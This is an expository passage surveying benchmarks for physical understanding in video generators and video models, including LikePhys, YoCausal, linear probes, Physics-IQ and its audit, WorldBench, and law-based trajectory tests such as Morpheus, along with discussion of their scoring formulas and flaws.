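These findings mean that a surprise value on its own is weak evidence that a model understands physics, and that even a matched pair can mislead if one kind of motion is always the impossible one. They don't account for V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys, because IntPhys also uses sets of four.

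### Denoising error in video generators

Most current video generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from video. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use this training task as a measure of surprise. They take a finished video $x$, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, have the generator estimate that noise, and calculate the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

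Here $x_t$ is the video at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, in practice over ten noise levels. The error stands in for likelihood, the video's probability under the generator. Up to a constant, it is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a low error goes with a high likelihood. The match isn't exact, because the bound can be tighter for some videos than for others.

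Yuan and colleagues simulated 12 scenarios, including colliding balls, draped cloth, a running tap and moving shadows, with ten variations of each. Every variation has valid videos and invalid ones with a single violation, such as a ball that bounces too high or a shadow without an object. For $R$ variations, with $M_r$ valid videos $x^+$ and $N_r$ invalid videos $x^-$ in variation $r$, the score is the *plausibility preference error*:

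$$E_r = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \mathcal{L}(x^{+}) \geq \mathcal{L}(x^{-})}{M_r N_r}, \qquad \text{PPE} = \frac{E_1 + \dots + E_R}{R}$$

For each variation, $E_r$ is the share of pairs in which the invalid video has an equal or lower error, and the PPE is the average of these shares. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Take the ball, the screen and the domino, with two valid videos, three invalid ones and made-up errors:

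| | Domino falls before contact (0.216) | Ball changes colour (0.212) | Ball never comes out (0.207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, slow ball (0.210)** | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **Valid, fast ball (0.214)** | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Three of the six comparisons are wrong, so the PPE is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. But the results follow a pattern, since the generator's error is always lowest on the video in which the ball never comes out, perhaps because less happens in it.

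The real results seem to show something similar. The best of the 12 generators, Hunyuan T2V, had an average PPE of 43.6%, and the worst, AnimateDiff, had 60.8%. These averages are fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the errors on individual scenarios are often far from 50% in either direction. Wan2.1-14B had an error of 13.3% on the swinging pendulum and 64.0% on river flow. Several older generators were wrong on more than 80% of the pairs with waving cloth, where the invalid videos include cloth that suddenly freezes. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events may sometimes be visually simpler, and so easier to model.

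The method needs access to the generator's noise estimates, which rules out outside tests of closed commercial models.

### Real videos played backwards

Simulated violations take work to make and cover only a few scenes. *YoCausal* avoids this work by playing real videos backwards. It has 1,232 clips of everyday events, physics experiments, people and animals. Its first score, the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), is the share of clips whose reversed version has a higher denoising error than the original.

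Not every reversed clip breaks a causal rule. If a ball rolls across an empty table at a steady speed, the reversed clip just shows a ball rolling the other way. If the ball knocks over a domino, the reversed clip shows the domino springing upright and sending the ball back. *YoCausal* therefore has a VLM sort the clips by whether they show a visible cause and effect, and calculates a second score, the Causality Cognition Index:

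$$\text{CCI} = \text{RSI}_{\text{causal}} - \text{RSI}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

Of the 13 generators, LTX-Video-2B had the highest RSI, 58.86%, compared with 79.08% for people. But its CCI was slightly below zero, so reversing a cause and its effect added nothing to its surprise. Wan2.1-14B had the highest CCI, 5.91 points, compared with 8.67 for people. That gap looks small partly because people do well on both causal and non-causal clips. The differences between models are also uncertain, because the standard error of a CCI would be close to 3 points even if the clips were split evenly between the two kinds.

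On the 500 clips of everyday events, 11 of the 13 generators had an RSI below 40%. HunyuanVideo scored 25.8%, compared with 86.5% on the clips of people. *YoCausal* attributes scores below 50% to models that have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time, and so have no preference or a slight preference for the reversed clip. But 25.8% on 500 clips is more than a slight preference. Something in those clips, possibly unrelated to causes, makes the reversed version reliably easier to denoise.

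A mismatch with the caption does not explain the higher error on reversed clips. The generators received a caption of the forward video in both conditions, which could have raised the error on the reversed clip, but removing the caption for three of the models lowered the RSI by only 0.9 to 2.4 points.

### Linear probes

Surprise is a single number, and it can miss information that a network holds but that has little effect on its prediction error. A *linear probe* looks for such information directly. As Bear and colleagues did for Physion, researchers freeze the model and fit a simple classifier to its activations $h$, here at a chosen layer. They choose weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two classes:

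$$\hat{y} = \mathbb{1}[\, w \cdot h + b > 0 \,]$$

If a probe trained on a layer's activations can distinguish plausible from implausible videos that it wasn't trained on, the layer carries information about plausibility in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself.

A video generator doesn't normally process a finished video, so Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran the generation process in reverse, from a real video in the generator's compressed format back to pure noise in 100 steps. They recorded the network's activations along the way, trained one probe per network block on 60% of the scenes, and tested each probe on the rest.

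Probes on the generator Wan-1.3B classified 81.27% of single videos correctly, compared with 71.36% for probes on a version of V-JEPA 2. Both figures are averages over the blocks and over the categories of IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on Wan's best block reached 88.90%. Probes on the compressed video alone did no better than chance, so the network must have computed the information itself. On IntPhys 2, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68% for all models, and the generators had no clear lead.

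The 71% for V-JEPA 2 is compatible with V-JEPA's 98% in the surprise test, because it comes from a different version of the model and the probe had to classify videos one at a time instead of comparing twins. Results also depend heavily on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), linear probes on the V-JEPA family got both videos right in 43% to 48% of MVP's minimal pairs, while probes that could relate different moments of a video got above 93%. Esmati and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions and moments before applying the probe, which discards most of the information about timing. Their result shows that plausibility is easier to read out of Wan with this method, but not that Wan contains more physics.

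Another objection is that the probes may be detecting a trace that the simulator left in the impossible videos. IntPhys prohibited training on impossible videos, but the probes do train on them. The chance-level result on the compressed video is evidence against a very simple trace, but not against one that takes some computation to find.

Esmati and colleagues also looked for physical quantities, which are more specific than a yes-or-no label. In simulated clips of a ball in flight, linear readouts from all three generators they tested recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and accounted for 88% to nearly 100% of the variation in its starting velocity. But the ball's position and speed are visible in the opening frames, so a network could represent both without representing how gravity will bend the path.

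### Do video generators contain a model of physics?

Yann LeCun, who proposed the type of architecture that V-JEPA uses, is one of Garrido's co-authors. They attribute V-JEPA's results to its general approach and conclude that "predicting in an abstract representation space is the key aspect". Their main evidence is the contrast with VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, and did barely better than untrained networks. They add that this doesn't prove that pixel prediction can't work.

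Later results justify that caution. Cosmos scored 85% in the surprise test on IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because its compressed format exists only to reproduce the picture. Esmati and colleagues then found readable information about plausibility in three more generators. A network can therefore separate possible from impossible videos in simple scenes without being trained to predict representations, though predicting representations may still be the better way to learn physics.

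A generator can score perfectly on a surprise test and still produce mostly impossible videos. Suppose it gives one correct continuation of a scene twice the likelihood of each of a thousand impossible ones. It will favor the correct continuation in every pairwise comparison and have a PPE of zero, but it will generate that continuation in only 2 of 1,002 attempts on average. Surprise tests also cover only the videos that testers chose, so they can miss errors that nobody thought to include.

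Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are connected in practice. Yuan and colleagues had people rate the physics in videos from the same generators, and the resulting ranking agreed with the PPE ranking on roughly 72% of pairs of models. For *YoCausal*, the equivalent figure is about 83%. But *YoCausal*'s ranking also correlates with parameter count and release date, so larger and newer models may be better at both tasks without one ability causing the other.

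Probes have the same limitation. They measure "what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses or contains" (*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, 2026). Esmati and colleagues tried to test whether the generator uses information about plausibility by adding noise to one block at a time during generation and checking whether the videos became less plausible. In Wan, noise reduced plausibility most around the third to fifth blocks, while plausibility was easiest to decode at block 22. This is weak evidence that the generator uses the information, because noise in an early block can spoil the whole picture and because they measured plausibility with the same kind of probe. They call their results correlational.

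Another line of work suggests that generators leave some of this information unused. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* describes a method by Kneifl and colleagues that probes a generator during denoising and discards candidates that look implausible. To the extent that this works, the generator's activations already indicate that a video will be implausible, but the generator still produces it.

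## Comparing a generated video with what really happened

The most direct way to score a model's videos is to film an experiment, give the model only the beginning, and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording, called the *reference video*.

### Physics-IQ

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used test of this kind. They filmed 66 experiments, with 38 on solid mechanics, 15 on fluids, and the rest on optics, heat and magnetism. Many are deliberately odd, so that a model can't succeed by repeating something common in its training data. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes and interrupts the chain. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper lands on a pillow.

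Three fixed cameras filmed every experiment twice, producing 396 videos of eight seconds each. The first three seconds are available as input, and the model has to predict the other five. Some models can take in several frames of video, while those that start from a single image get only the last frame before the prediction begins, called the *switch frame*. Motamed and colleagues picked the switch frames by hand. For the dominoes, it shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Models that accept text also get a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

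### Motion maps and the four measures

Because the cameras never move, a simple program can find motion by looking for changes in brightness. It converts each frame to greyscale, blurs it slightly, and subtracts a running average of the earlier frames. It marks the pixels where the difference exceeds a threshold, then removes stray specks and fills holes. The result is a black-and-white video, the *motion mask*, which the program can collapse over time into a single picture, the *motion map*. The mask marks changes rather than objects, so it also picks up moving shadows and, briefly, the place a ball has just left.

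Three of the four measures are versions of *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area.

- **Spatial IoU** asks where things moved. If $R$ and $G$ are the pixels that the masks mark at any time in the real and the generated video, it is $|R \cap G| / |R \cup G|$.
- **Spatiotemporal IoU** asks where and when. It is the same ratio for each frame separately, averaged over the frames.
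- **Weighted spatial IoU** asks where and how much. If $r_i$ and $g_i$ are the shares of frames in which the masks mark pixel $i$, it is $\sum_i \min(r_i, g_i) / \sum_i \max(r_i, g_i)$.
- **Mean squared error (MSE)** asks how the action looks. It is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two videos, so lower is better.

Suppose a real ball crosses eight equal squares in eight frames, and the mask marks only the square the ball is in.

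| Generated ball | Spatial | Spatiotemporal | Weighted spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off one frame late | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Stops halfway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hits something halfway and rolls back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Takes the correct path in the wrong colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the weighted measure distinguishes the ball that stops from the one that rolls back. The wrong colour would show up only in the pixel error. The score of zero for a late start is exaggerated, because a filmed ball usually moves by less than its own width between frames, but the spatiotemporal measure also penalises timing errors heavily in real videos.

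None of the four metrics measures a physical quantity, and Motamed and colleagues call them proxies. In the published version of the paper, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) say they decided not to use VLMs as judges because VLMs were not yet sensitive enough to violations of physics. CausalCascade, a benchmark that changes one cause in a scene, uses the same metrics.

### Why the second take sets the ceiling

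Two real recordings of one experiment don't match perfectly either, because small differences in friction or in the starting push change the motion. On average, the second take of a Physics-IQ experiment has a spatial IoU of 0.678 with the first, a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535 and a weighted one of 0.577. Motamed and colleagues therefore count the match between the two takes as the most that anyone can reasonably expect of a model, and set it to 100%. With $\bar{v}$ for a model's average on a measure and $\bar{r}$ for the second take's average, both against the first take, the score is:

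$$\text{Physics-IQ} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\bar{v}_{\text{S}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{S}}} + \frac{\bar{v}_{\text{ST}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{ST}}} + \frac{\bar{v}_{\text{W}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{W}}}\right) - \left(\bar{v}_{\text{MSE}} - \bar{r}_{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

The pixel error has little effect on the score in this formula. It took less than one point out of 100 from the best model, VideoPoet, and about three from Sora, which had the largest error.

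The ceiling also contains a mistake that makes it too high. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports that for 14 of the 66 experiments, the centre camera's two takes are the same file, which the benchmark's documentation now notes. A file overlaps perfectly with its own copy, so including these pairs raises the mean overlap across the three measures from about 0.44 to about 0.56. Correcting the ceiling would raise the models' overlap scores on that camera by roughly a quarter but would barely change their ranking.

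### Physics and looks in the models of 2024

Motamed and colleagues tested eight versions of six models. To measure visual realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same experiment and asked which one was generated. The closer Gemini's accuracy is to the 50% expected from guessing, the more realistic the generator's videos look.

| Model | Physics-IQ score (%) | Gemini spots the generated video (%) |
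|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3 |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9 |
| Runway Gen 3, given one frame | 22.8 | 74.8 |
| Sora, given one frame | 10.0 | 55.6 |

Sora's videos looked the most realistic but scored lowest on physics. Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.249). One of Runway's failures shows how a sequence can be impossible even when each frame looks fine. As somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears out of nowhere and catches fire.

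These results show that a realistic video can have bad physics, but they don't establish that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, because with only eight data points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also scored lower because it often cut to another shot or moved the camera despite instructions not to, and a camera movement changes pixels all over the frame whether or not the physics is right. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to improve substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

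None of these models is current. As of June 2026, the best reported score on the original benchmark was 62.6. It came from a method that guides a video generator with V-JEPA 2, the model from the surprise tests.

### What the audit found

By then developers were reporting Physics-IQ scores for new models and building methods to improve them. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's 198 reference videos (the first takes from all three cameras) and their prompts. Two of the benchmark's creators advised them.

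Rädsch and colleagues judged 69 of the 198 prompts unclear. Some were wrong about the video or didn't make clear which actions had already happened by the switch frame. Others were too vague or left out something that the outcome depends on. They also found 59 videos with artefacts, meaning motion that isn't part of the effect under study. In several experiments, for instance, the tool that releases a falling object keeps moving and shows up more brightly on the motion map than the object does. No model could predict such movements, so they removed them by freezing the affected part of the picture, or the whole picture once the effect was over.

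Their numbers are inconsistent. They report that 20 videos have both problems, which would leave $69 + 59 - 20 = 108$ affected videos, or 54.5%. But they also say they refined 57.6% of the samples, or 114 videos, which would mean that only 14 have both problems. By either count, more than half of the benchmark needed repair.

The third change is to the formula. The original score divides by an average over all experiments, so experiments don't count equally. Suppose the average overlap between takes is 0.6. In an experiment where the two takes overlap by only 0.3, a video as good as the second take earns 0.5. Where they overlap by 0.9, it earns 1.5. The new formula compares each generated video $n$ with the second take of the same experiment:

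$$s_n = \frac{q_{\text{S}} + q_{\text{ST}} + q_{\text{W}} + q_{\text{MSE}}}{4}$$

Each $q$ is a ratio with a ceiling of 1. For the three overlap measures it is $v/r$, the generated video's value divided by the second take's. For the pixel error it is $r/v$, because a lower error is better. The benchmark score is the average of $s_n$ over all 198 samples. With invented numbers:

| Measure | Generated video ($v$) | Second take ($r$) | Ratio |
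|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial IoU | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Spatiotemporal IoU | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Weighted spatial IoU | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| MSE | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

The score is $(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.3875$, or about 0.39. If the pixel error doubled to 0.010, the score would fall by 0.05 to about 0.34, whereas under the original formula it would fall by only 0.005. The new formula therefore penalises a model much more heavily for moving the camera or changing colours.

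The cut-off at 1 means that even a real recording would average less than 100%. A third take, scored as if a model had generated it, would match the first take better than the second take does in some experiments and worse in others. The cut-off prevents the better matches from offsetting the worse ones. Duplicated takes are also a problem because the pixel error between two copies of a file is zero, which makes the pixel-error ratio zero for any generated video that differs from the recording at all.

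### How much the prompt matters

Rädsch and colleagues generated four full sets of videos from each of six image-to-video models, with the old prompts and again with new ones. The new prompts describe the action more precisely and add fixed instructions to use a particular video style, keep the camera still, and include nothing beyond the described set-up. The table gives mean scores out of 100.

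| Model | Original test | Only the prompts changed | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting pairs. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 11 have the same order in the original and the fully revised test and 4 have swapped, so tau is $(11 - 4)/15$, which Rädsch and colleagues give as 0.46. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Changing the prompts was enough to produce three of the four swaps. The fourth, between Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo, appeared only when artefacts were also removed, which lowered Wan 2.2's score more than any other model's. The new formula didn't change the order.

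Sora 2 doubled its score mainly because the new prompts reduced its unwanted camera movement, so its low score with the old prompts was poor evidence that it hadn't learned mechanics. The score also depended on the date of the test. In a single run in October 2025, shortly after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the old prompts. By December, its score with the same prompts had fallen to 13.5. Its pixel error was about eight times as high, which suggests that the camera had started to move. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it is larger than the effect of any of their corrections, so a score for a commercial model needs a date as well as a version number.

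A clearer prompt can also give away part of the answer. Rädsch and colleagues compare a good prompt to an exam question, which should specify the set-up without revealing the result. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The old prompt described only this, and in HunyuanVideo's video the ball stopped short of the duck. The new prompt adds that the ball "hits the rubber duck". This removes a real ambiguity about the ball's speed, but the model no longer has to predict whether the ball reaches the duck, only what happens to the duck afterwards.

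### WorldBench

A low overall score on a complicated experiment doesn't show which part of the physics a model got wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses videos that each test a single concept. Its first part has 425 simulated and 44 filmed videos about motion, hidden objects, support and perspective. A tracking program, SAM 2, outlines the objects in the generated video, and the score is the average IoU between these outlines and the true ones. Unlike a motion mask, an outline also covers objects at rest.

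Upadhyay and colleagues ran this part on NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which continue a short video. The diffusion version of Cosmos-1 averaged 0.45 over 33 frames of simulated video but only 0.26 over 121 frames, because errors build up as the prediction gets longer. It scored 0.73 when an object passed behind thin columns and 0.35 when it passed behind a solid wall and came out the other side, much like the ball and the screen. The larger version of Cosmos-2 scored lower on average than the smaller one (0.27 against 0.32).

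The low score behind the wall could mean that Cosmos-1 loses track of hidden objects, or only that it misplaces them. A ball that is half its own width out of place has an IoU of only about 0.24 with the true one, so a model that keeps track of the ball but gets its speed slightly wrong would also score badly. The scene isolates one concept, but the score still depends on whether the object exists, where it is and what shape it has. The scores do follow human opinion fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between IoU and 50 people's ratings of the quality of motion in the generated videos.

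The second part of WorldBench has 279 videos of objects that fall, slide down a ramp or sink in a thick liquid, and 234 of them were filmed. Here Upadhyay and colleagues track the object in the generated video and calculate gravity, friction or viscosity from its motion, instead of comparing the video with the recording frame by frame. On their own recordings of falling objects, the method gives 9.78 m/s² for gravity, close to the true 9.81.

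The generated videos vary widely. On the filmed drops, the smaller Cosmos-2 averaged 8.9 m/s², which is good, but the standard deviation was 4.8, so many drops were far too fast or too slow. On simulated drops, it averaged 4.3, Kling 3.0, a commercial model that starts from one image, averaged 5.8, and CogVideoX averaged −0.2, so the object hardly fell. Most models correctly gave rubber more friction than plastic, but few distinguished honey from glycerine, although honey is more than ten times as viscous.

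Some of the low values for gravity may come from slow motion. A video at half speed shows a quarter of the true acceleration, and a single starting image doesn't show how fast the scene should play. The Cosmos models were given several frames, and Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the image-to-video models' worse results to the missing information about time. They also chose their prompts based on the results those prompts gave on the benchmark, so poor wording is a less likely explanation here than it was for Physics-IQ.

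### One recording, several valid futures

A scene can have several valid futures, but a fixed reference video shows only one of them. Scoring against it lowers the score of every other continuation, including those that would have been just as correct. Rädsch and colleagues concede that this can penalise a plausible video. A multiple-choice test can avoid this problem because its designer can check that the other options are wrong.

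One reply is to choose experiments with little room for variation. If the first domino is already tipping, the chain will fall as far as the duck and stop there. WorldBench includes a bounce in the input for its bouncing-ball videos, so the model can infer how bouncy the ball is. This works well for comparing outcomes but less well for comparing pixels. Even under Physics-IQ's controlled conditions, two real takes of the same experiment overlap by less than half on average.

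Filming a second take allows for this variation on average, but the tester still doesn't know which other futures are valid. A video identical to the second take scores 100%, while one identical to a third take, in which the ball happened to roll left instead of right, could score far lower.

Clearer prompts help when the uncertainty comes from something a person could have described, such as how fast the ball leaves the pipe. More input frames also help, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. In the original Physics-IQ results, VideoPoet scored 29.5% with several frames and 20.3% with one. Neither helps with smoke, splashes or a ball that lands squarely on a peg, because the outcome depends on differences too small for any camera to record or any prompt to describe.

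### How a single recording rewards hedging

Comparison with one recording adds noise, which a tester could handle by averaging over more scenes and accepting worse scores for every model. But Li and Wang show that it also favours the wrong kind of model. Suppose a ball falls onto a peg and lands one unit to the left or right, with equal probability. The table gives three models' average scores under three rules, and lower is better in each column.

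| What the model generates | Squared error, one video | Distance, one video | Distance, two-video score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right equally often (correct) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the middle (impossible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an object is equally likely to go left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is that it goes down the middle, which never happens. A model that correctly generates one path or the other will pick the wrong one half the time, which gives a large error, while the middle is never very far off. In a video, the equivalent of the middle is a blur that blends both paths.

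The last column uses Li and Wang's remedy, which is to generate two videos, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same start and give credit for the difference between them:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{d(x_1, y) + d(x_2, y) - d(x_1, x_2)}{2}$$

Here $y$ is the recording and $d$ is the distance between two videos. An ordinary test measures the average of the first two distances. Subtracting half of the third distance cancels the penalty for generating varied futures. Varying the videos at random doesn't help a model, because videos that are far from the recording raise the first two distances. On average, no model can score better than one that generates each future as often as it really occurs.

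Motion masks lead to a different kind of hedging. If neither video shows motion in a given frame, Physics-IQ counts the two empty masks as a perfect match. When it is uncertain whether an object will still be moving, a model can therefore score best by showing it at rest. Li and Wang calculate that if correctly showing motion gives an expected overlap of 0.3, showing none scores better on average unless the probability of motion is at least 77%. This may explain why Lumiere, when it started from one image, had the lowest spatial IoU of the eight versions in the original results but the highest spatiotemporal IoU. Videos with little motion could produce that combination.

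Li and Wang then tested five open video generators, including CogVideoX. These are diffusion models, which normally remove noise in 35 or 50 steps. With only two steps, they tend to blur moving objects and stop them too early. Four of the five still scored slightly higher on Physics-IQ with two steps, but the gain was clear only for CogVideoX, which rose from 30.1 to 35.6. Its videos overlapped barely more with the recording (0.20, up from 0.17), but videos it generated of the same scene overlapped much more with each other (0.47, up from 0.26). Nearly all of the gain came from scenes in which the real objects were still at least half the time. On a version of Physics-IQ built on the two-video score, all five models did worse with two steps.

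The original scores still have some value. A model whose domino chain carries on past the duck has made a mistake, whichever formula the tester uses. But small differences in score can come from one model making more cautious predictions, and a developer who tunes a model to raise its score may make its videos blurrier and more static.

The two-video score removes the reward for hedging, but it is hard to read as a measure of how much physics a model has learned. A perfect simulator would score about 1, yet a model that produced only tiny specks of random motion would get about 0.70 for the part based on motion masks. The five generators scored between 0.70 and 0.77 overall with their normal number of steps. Li and Wang also scored the second real take as if a model had generated it every time. It got only 0.59, lower than any of the generators, because the score penalizes a model that always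 gives the same answer for overconfidence.

When the odds of each outcome are known, a tester doesn't need a recording of a real event. *CaliBench* (2026) generates 32 videos for each of nine scenes, including dice, roulette and a Galton board, in which a ball bounces down through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. It then compares how often each outcome occurs with the true odds. On a real board, the middle bin gets about a quarter of the balls. In videos from one version of the generator Wan, all 29 balls that could be followed landed in the middle bin. That version beat Runway Gen-4.5 when scored by distance from single outcomes, but lost when scored against the full set of odds.

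For a splash or a curl of smoke, nobody knows how likely each possible outcome is, and filming enough takes to estimate this would be a lot of work. All the valid outcomes obey the same physical laws, and some tests, such as *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), check directly whether a generated video obeys them, without any reference video.

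## Measuring whether generated motion obeys physical laws

A thrown ball can take many paths, but without air resistance all of them are parabolas. A tester can therefore measure the motion in a generated video and check it against an equation, or check whether a quantity such as energy stays constant.

### From pixels to a score

A tracking program such as SAM 2 first outlines the object in each frame. The centre of that outline gives the object's position in pixels.

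The tester then calculates speeds and accelerations from the differences in position between frames. Small tracking errors become large errors in acceleration, so the positions usually need smoothing. Collisions also cause errors. If two balls collide between frames 20 and 21, the change in position between those frames mixes the speeds before and after the collision. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests generators on colliding balls, avoids this by taking the speeds from the previous interval and calculating how the collision should change them.

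Next come the conversions from pixels to metres and from frames to seconds, which are the hardest part with a generated video. Suppose a ball falls from rest through $y$ pixels in $n$ frames. With $s$ metres per pixel and $f$ frames per second, the drop height is $h = sy$, the time is $t = n/f$, and gravity is

$$g = \frac{2h}{t^2} = \frac{2\,s\,y\,f^2}{n^2}$$

The tester can count $y$ and $n$, but any absolute figure for gravity also depends on an assumption about size and speed, because a generated scene has no real size or recording speed. Suppose the ball takes 12 frames to land in a video that plays at 24 frames a second. If the drop is 1.2 metres, the calculated gravity is 9.6 m/s², close to the true 9.81. If the scene is a miniature and the drop is 20 centimetres, the same frames give 1.6 m/s², about the gravity of the Moon. Slow motion would make both figures too low, and may explain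 some of WorldBench's low values for gravity.

A tester can specify distances and playback speed in the prompt. The prompt for the free-fall task in *PhysQ2QBench* (2026) gives the release heights and asks for a constant frame rate and normal speed. But a model may not follow such instructions. Sora, for example, did not keep the camera still when Physics-IQ's prompts required it.

Finally, the tester compares the trajectory with the law and converts the deviation into a score.

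### Two balls dropped from different heights

A second ball in the same scene removes the need for any conversion. Both balls share the same scale, playback speed and gravity, so all three cancel when the tester divides one fall by the other:

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{t_1}{t_2} = \sqrt{\frac{h_1}{h_2}}$$

If one ball starts 100 pixels above the floor and the other 400 pixels, the higher ball must take twice as long to land, regardless of the balls' size or mass and whether or not the clip is in slow motion. The camera has to stay still, the balls have to be equally far from it, and both have to start from rest at the same moment.

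Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured gravity both ways. For the absolute measurement, they rendered an image of a ball 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground, had each model generate a video from it, and timed the fall. The balls fell far too slowly in every model's videos. To check whether the clips were just in slow motion, they estimated one speed correction per model from 30 clips and applied it to 45 others. The correction brought the average accelerations close to Earth's gravity, but individual clips still ranged from much too slow to much too fast.

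| Generator | Mean gravity (m/s²) | Range after speed correction (m/s²) | Mean lag of the higher ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 1.3 to 29 | 6.7 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.8 to 321 | 2.2 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.4 to 70 | −2.8 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.8 to 49 | −4.2 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.8 to 76 | 4.0 |

With only one correction per model, the errors could still come from each clip having its own scale and speed. The two-ball test in the last column rules out that explanation. It measures how much longer the higher ball takes to fall the distance that the lower ball fell before landing. With correct physics, this lag is zero at any playback speed. Veo 3's higher balls were nearly seven frames late on average, and Wan 5B's were about four frames early.

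Individual results varied widely around these averages. Veo 3's lag ranged from −42 to 28 frames, though errors in gravity may not account for all of that range. If a model holds the higher ball still for a few frames before it drops, the ratio is wrong even if the fall itself is right. Adding information to the prompt didn't help. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues stated the height, the size of the ball and the position of the camera, the mean gravity in Veo 3's videos fell from 2.27 to 1.63 m/s².

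### Morpheus

The benchmark Morpheus tests a wider range of equations, mostly with a single object. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds it from about 130 real experiments with falling and thrown objects, pendulums, springs, ramps and collisions. The generators continue each recording from its opening frames. The rest of each recording serves only to check the method, since real footage should score close to 1.

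Tragoudaras and colleagues showed that even correct videos can score badly in a direct comparison. They used Physics-IQ's measures to compare pairs of real recordings of the same phenomenon, and the spatiotemporal overlap was only 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions. The starting conditions in each pair differed slightly, so this comparison is harsher than the one between Physics-IQ's two takes.

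Morpheus first discards videos in which the object vanishes, the number of objects changes or hardly anything moves. It then calculates two scores. For the *Dynamical score*, a small neural network learns a trajectory that has to satisfy both the tracked positions and the law. It does so by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{T}_i - T_i \rVert^2 + \lambda L_{\text{physics}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the tracked position in frame $i$, $\hat{T}_i$ is the network's position, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For a falling ball, $L_{\text{physics}}$ measures how far the network's trajectory departs from $\ddot{y} = -g$ (constant downward acceleration) and $\dot{x} = 0$ (no sideways motion). If the ball in the video obeys the law, one trajectory can satisfy both terms. Otherwise, the network's trajectory can't fully satisfy both, and its remaining distance from the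 tracked positions lowers the score.

The *Physical Invariance score* uses quantities that should stay constant. For a falling ball, one of them is the energy per unit of mass:

$$\frac{E}{m} = \frac{1}{2}\left(v_x^2 + v_y^2\right) + g\,y$$

If a generated ball falls at a steady speed, its kinetic energy stays the same while its potential energy drops, so their sum drops too. The more this sum varies over the video, the lower the score.

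Tragoudaras and colleagues show that the Dynamical score doesn't depend on the scale of the picture, so it can be used without knowing how many metres each pixel represents. But the score tests whether the acceleration is constant, not whether its value is correct, so a ball falling with the Moon's gravity can get a perfect score.

Real recordings got Dynamical scores of 0.96 to 0.99 and Physical Invariance scores of at least 0.90. The best generator, a version of Wan2.1, had a combined score of 0.66, but it received the last frame as well as the first, so it did not have to predict where the object would end up. Among models that did have to predict this, Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.59 when it received several opening frames, compared with 0.50 for generation from a single frame.

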